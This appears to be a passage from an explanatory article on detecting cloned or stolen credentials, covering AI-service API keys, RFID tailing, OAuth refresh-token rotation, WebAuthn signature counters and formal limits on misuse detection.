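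Nobody seems to have published a test of this on calls to AI models, but the support-ticket job illustrates it. At 09:15 the job calls the model and gets back the value K7. At 09:20 a thief copies the key and K7, and at 09:22 calls the model with them. The service accepts K7 and gives the thief K8. At 09:30 the job sends K7, which raises an alarm because the service has already replaced it. The alarm is raised whether the thief called from Singapore or from a rented server in Frankfurt with the right client software.

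The reused value also dates the theft. K7 was current only from 09:15 to 09:22, so somebody copied it, or made the backup it came from, in those seven minutes.

### Who calls next

After someone copies a tag or a key, there are three possible outcomes:

- The genuine user returns first, and the clone raises an alarm at its first use.
- The clone appears first and passes, and the genuine user's next use raises the alarm.
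- The genuine user never returns, and nothing raises an alarm.

Let $\Theta$ be the probability that the genuine user appears at least once more after the copying. If the user does return, let $T_g$ be the time until then, and let $T_c$ be the time until the clone's first use. The first two outcomes have the probabilities

$$\Theta\,P(T_g<T_c)\quad\text{and}\quad\Theta\,P(T_g>T_c),$$

which add up to $\Theta$. The detection rate is therefore simply the probability that the genuine user appears again. The thief's speed affects only whether the alarm comes before or after the first stolen use.

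The support-ticket job runs every fifteen minutes. If a thief copies its secret at a random moment and uses it five minutes later, there is a one-in-three chance that the job has run in between, in which case the thief's first call raises an alarm. If the thief waits fifteen minutes or more, the first call always raises an alarm.

Lehtonen and colleagues estimated these probabilities for building access cards from a public record of card use. If a thief clones a card as its owner opens a door and first uses the clone two hours later, that use has a 41% chance of raising an alarm. If the thief waits 24 hours, the chance is 72%. The genuine card appeared again in 99.15% of cases, so almost every clone would eventually cause an alarm.

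The 99.15% figure is less informative than it looks. Every card has one last scan in the record. If the calculation gave each scan equal weight, 99.15% only means that the average card had about 118 scans. A longer record would give a higher figure even if nobody's habits changed. The figure also excludes deliberate trace hijacking, described earlier, where the detection rate is close to zero.

### Tailing

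A synchronised secret needs a live connection to the server at every scan. In the tests by Lehtonen and colleagues, reading a tag took 864 milliseconds on average, and the secret accounted for 555 of them. Lost updates also cause false alarms on genuine tags.

Zanetti and colleagues designed "tailing" for supply chains with unreliable readers and companies that don't share all their data. Each tag carries a short row of random symbols, the tail, and a pointer to the symbol that changed last. A reader moves the pointer forward one place, going back to the start after the last, and writes a new random symbol there, all without contacting a server. A central detector later collects the entries and checks each neighbouring pair.

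If the tail has $t$ symbols, and entry $i$ has tail $T_i$ and pointer $p_i$, the two rules are

$$T_{i+1}[n]=T_i[n]\ \text{ for all } n\ne p_{i+1},\qquad p_{i+1}-p_i\equiv 1 \pmod t.$$

Only the symbol at the new pointer position may change, and the pointer must move exactly one place. In this invented example, a counterfeiter copies the tag after the first entry.

| Entry | Tag | Tail | Pointer | Result of the check |
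|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | genuine | Q T M | 2 | – |
| 2 | genuine | Q T H | 3 | passes |
| 3 | clone | Q T V | 3 | fails, because the pointer has not moved |
| 4 | genuine | B T H | 1 | fails, because the third symbol has changed from V to H |

The tail preserves evidence across gaps because old symbols stay on the tag until the pointer returns to them. If only entries 1 and 4 reach the detector, the pointer has moved two places instead of one, which suggests one missing entry. The detector can then allow changes to the third and first symbols, but it still requires the T in the middle to match. The more robust version of tailing allows up to three missing entries between neighbours. If the tag held a single random value instead of a tail, the value would not match after a missing entry, and the detector couldn't distinguish a lost entry from a clone.

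The method needs very little memory. One-bit symbols worked best, and five of them fit into 8 bits with a three-bit pointer. The simulations used 16 bits, with twelve symbols and a four-bit pointer.

Zanetti and colleagues simulated a supply chain of 15 companies that handled 1,000 genuine products and 10 clones a day. On average, readers missed 5% of tags, 5% of writes failed, and 5% of entries never reached the detector, so more than 60% of traces contained at least one error. The table compares tailing, synchronised secrets, and a fixed rule. Under the rule, a product shipped from one company must next arrive at another, and a product received by a company must next leave from there.

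| Method | Clones detected | False alarm rate | Clones detected with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailing | 93% | 0.95% | 80% |
| Synchronised secret, allowing for failed writes | 93% | 16% | 37% |
| Synchronised secret, original version | 94% | 35% | 38% |
| Shipping and receiving rule | 89% | 32% | 34% |

With 100 genuine products for every clone, about half of tailing's alarms would be correct at the 0.95% false-alarm rate. To avoid false alarms altogether, the detector waits for a second failed check in the same trace before raising an alarm.

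Zanetti and colleagues argue that methods that learn normal routes fail when a supply chain changes or a company recalls products, while tailing doesn't depend on routes. However, they didn't simulate a learned model such as Lehtonen's, so the table doesn't show how large tailing's advantage over such a model would be.

The comparison also understates how well synchronised secrets would work in most online services. Once the detector allows for failed writes, its remaining false alarms come from entries that never reach it. In an AI service, the server that checks the secret also issues the next one, so it can't miss a use it accepted. Tailing would be more useful to an operator whose regional servers check calls separately and combine their logs later.

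Neither method copes well with dishonest readers. When the counterfeiter controlled half the readers, tailing's detection rate fell to 27%.

### Token rotation in OAuth

Some online services already use rotating secrets. Under the OAuth standard, an application often holds two tokens. It sends a short-lived access token with each request and exchanges a longer-lived refresh token for a new access token when the old one expires.

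The IETF, which publishes internet standards, issued its current security guidance for OAuth in January 2025. For applications that can't keep a secret of their own, such as phone apps, a service must either tie the refresh token to one copy of the application or rotate it. With rotation, each time the application exchanges its refresh token for a new access token, the service also issues a new refresh token and invalidates the old one. The service keeps a record of which tokens came from the same sign-in. If someone presents an invalidated token, the service revokes the active one, and the genuine application has to obtain authorisation again.

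The software library Django OAuth Toolkit rotates refresh tokens automatically, but it revokes the whole family of tokens after a replay only if the developer turns that on, according to its *RFC 9700 Security Best Current Practice*. Without revocation, a thief who refreshes first could keep a working token while the owner gets an error.

It is unclear how far AI companies follow this guidance for their own tokens, and a plain API key doesn't rotate. In a coding tool or chat application that does use rotation, it would limit a theft more than prevent it. If access tokens last an hour and a thief copies both the access token and the refresh token, then refreshes first, the owner's next refresh raises the alarm up to an hour later. In an hour, the thief who made 500,000 calls in under eight hours would have made more than 60,000. A thief who copies only the access token raises no alarm, because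 they never present a refresh token, but they lose access when the access token expires.

### Signature counters and device-bound keys

WebAuthn is the standard for signing in with a passkey or a hardware security key. The device holds a private key and signs a fresh message from the website at each sign-in, so an eavesdropper learns nothing reusable. The standard's latest version, *Web Authentication* Level 3, became a formal recommendation of the World Wide Web Consortium on 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *webauthn level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*.

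The signed message includes a signature counter meant to reveal cloned keys. ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023) explains that a device may leave the counter at zero, but once a website has seen a higher value, the counter must increase at every sign-in. If the website has stored 41 and a clone signs in with 42, the original's next sign-in also uses 42 and fails the check. The standard, as quoted by Firstyear (2021) and the sign-in software project Shibboleth, treats an equal or lower value as a sign of possible cloning. Websites should include this sign in their risk scoring, but each can decide whether to reject the sign-in.

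A counter is weaker evidence than a random value because it only has to increase. Suppose a device uses one counter for several websites, and the first website last received 41. A clone signs in to that website with 42. The owner then uses the original device to sign in to two other websites before returning to the first with 44. The first website has received 41, 42 and 44, which always increase, so it has no reason to raise an alarm.

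In practice, the counter is often missing. The 2025 blog post *Passkey has a theft detection feature* reports that Apple, Google and Microsoft always return zero for passkeys that they sync between a user's devices. Miller, in a discussion of test tools for WebAuthn, also describes a constant zero as correct for a synced passkey. A synced passkey is a legitimate copy, and it is difficult to keep one counter across a phone and a laptop that may both be offline. ImperialViolet advises websites to ignore the counter.

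Websites can at least tell which passkeys might have copies. NIST, the American standards agency, describes a flag that indicates whether a device can sync its key to another device. A website could apply the counter check only to keys that stay on one device.

Keys that can't leave a device can also prevent misuse instead of detecting it. The IETF's alternative to rotation is to bind a refresh token cryptographically to one copy of the application, which must prove that it holds a private key. A stolen token is useless without that key. Somebody who copies an AI agent's disk also gets the key if it is stored in an ordinary file, but if it is in a security chip, the clone can't prove its identity on another machine. A thief who controls the original machine can still make calls from there.

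### When misuse is detectable at all

Milner, Cremers and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets*, worked out when anyone can detect misuse with no false alarms, so that a service could safely revoke a key without asking a person. Their basic result is that a detector with no false alarms must stay silent after a theft if everything the observers know could also have come about without one, because otherwise it would raise the same alarm when nothing had been stolen. This holds however the observers combine their information.

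A theft is therefore undetectable if the thief never uses the secret, or if the thief behaves exactly as the owner would have and the owner does nothing more. Otherwise, certain detection requires one of three kinds of observation:

- A single message could never occur without a theft.
- Several messages are each possible but contradict one another.
- A message exists that required the observer to act first, and the observer didn't act.

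Nearly every call a thief makes with an ordinary API key is one that the owner could have made, so the provider can seldom be certain that a key has been stolen. The owner is in a better position because it can compare the provider's count of calls with its own, as the support-ticket company did. This is the third kind of observation, and it would be conclusive if both sides had complete records.

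Rotating secrets give the provider evidence based on contradictions between calls. A single-use value should appear in only one call, so two calls with the same value contradict each other, even if each looks normal. Milner and colleagues place tailing in this category too.

They recommend tying every message to earlier ones and including unpredictable values. A plain count of messages isn't enough against an attacker who can impersonate both sides. Such an attacker could send three messages to the provider in the customer's name, then intercept the customer's next three and answer them in the provider's name, so that both counters agree again. If each message instead contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of all the random values exchanged so far, the attacker can't make the two histories match again. An ordinary thief with a copied key can't impersonate the provider, but somebody who has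 taken over a gateway between the customer and the provider might be able to.

Milner and colleagues also designed a clone-detecting version of the identity card that American defence personnel use to enter buildings. At each use, the card creates a new signing key and commits to using it next time. If the original has been used since it was copied, the clone's first use raises an alarm. If not, the original's next use does. These match the first two outcomes for RFID tags, and here a computer-checked proof supports them. The proof assumes that a card never has two sessions with the same reader system at once.

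### Which premises remain

Rotating secrets change the detection argument from the first section more than any improvement to the access model could.

| Premise | Synchronised secret or token rotation | Tailing | Signature counter | Device-bound key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | stricter | stricter | stricter | one key per device |
| Continued activity | needed | needed | needed | not needed |
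| Regularity | not needed | not needed | not needed | not needed |
| Separability | not needed | not needed | not needed | not needed |
| Ignorable gaps | updates must arrive | short accidental gaps are harmless | missed sign-ins are harmless | not needed |

Rotating-secret schemes do not compare current behaviour with past behaviour, so they do not require the owner to behave regularly or differently from a thief. The owner can change models, move to another continent or replace a script with an agent without causing an alarm, and a thief gains nothing by imitating the owner. The operator also needs no training log, which a thief might already have contaminated.

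Rotating secrets still require the genuine user to be active after the copying, but only once, and this can happen before the clone starts. The method would therefore detect the stolen 02:00 backup even if the thief started it only after the original agent had stopped. The original would have replaced the secret saved in that backup during the morning, so the stolen copy would raise an alarm at its first call.

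Rotating secrets require exclusive use of a credential more strictly than learned patterns do. A learned model can adapt to two replicas that share a key. With a shared rotating secret, the first replica to call makes the other's value outdated, even if both run in the same building. A single program has the same problem when it sends ten calls at once, because all ten carry the same value and nine look like replays. Changing the value at every call is therefore impractical for most AI services. Hourly rotation is easier, provided that one process handles it for each instance and every instance has its own credential, as described earlier.

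### Lost updates

The remaining premise, that gaps can be ignored, now depends on whether updates arrive. Suppose the support-ticket job sends K7, the service replaces it with K8, and the connection fails before the answer arrives. The job retries with K7 and looks like a clone. If this happens to one call in 10,000, a provider with 10,000 such keys, each used for 96 calls a day, gets 96 false alarms a day.

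Lehtonen and colleagues claim that their method produces no pure false alarms, but only if acknowledgements prevent lost updates. In an AI service, the job's next call could serve as the acknowledgement. The service would keep accepting K7 until somebody uses its replacement.

If the service answers a repeated K7 by sending K8 again, a thief and an owner who happen to take turns can both stay up to date indefinitely. If it answers each K7 with a different new value, the first of these values to come back invalidates the others, and the next call using one of the others raises an alarm. Allowing the retry then delays detection by one step but doesn't hide the theft.

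Restoring an agent from a backup causes a similar false alarm, even if the original crashed, because the restored agent holds an old secret. The operator can avoid this by issuing a new secret with every restore.

### An alarm does not identify the thief

If no update was lost and nobody restored a backup, an outdated value proves that two parties have held the same secret, but it doesn't prove which one is the thief. In the example above, the genuine job set off the alarm at 09:30 by presenting an outdated value, while the thief held the current one.

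Lehtonen and colleagues estimate that the clone raises the alarm half the time, a far larger share than for Deckard. Their access-card figures imply that this share rises with the thief's delay, from about 41% after two hours to about 73% after 24 hours. A service that blocks only the party with the old value would therefore often lock out the owner and leave the thief connected.

An OAuth service can't examine the two parties as an inspector can examine two boxes of medicine, so it revokes access for both. A person at a laptop can sign in again, but an unattended agent may stop until somebody notices, with the risks described earlier for an agent that pays invoices. The usage log can help the operator decide whose calls to investigate, since the thief may have used an unfamiliar network or model.

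Revoking access for both parties also creates a new attack. Under the OAuth rule, anyone who finds an old refresh token can cut off the genuine application by presenting it, even though the token no longer gives access to anything. Lehtonen and colleagues describe a similar attack on tags, in which somebody briefly impersonates a genuine tag so that the genuine one sets off the next alarm. They consider it unlikely in supply chains because the attacker needs access to an authorised reader. The OAuth attack can be carried out over the internet with only the old token.
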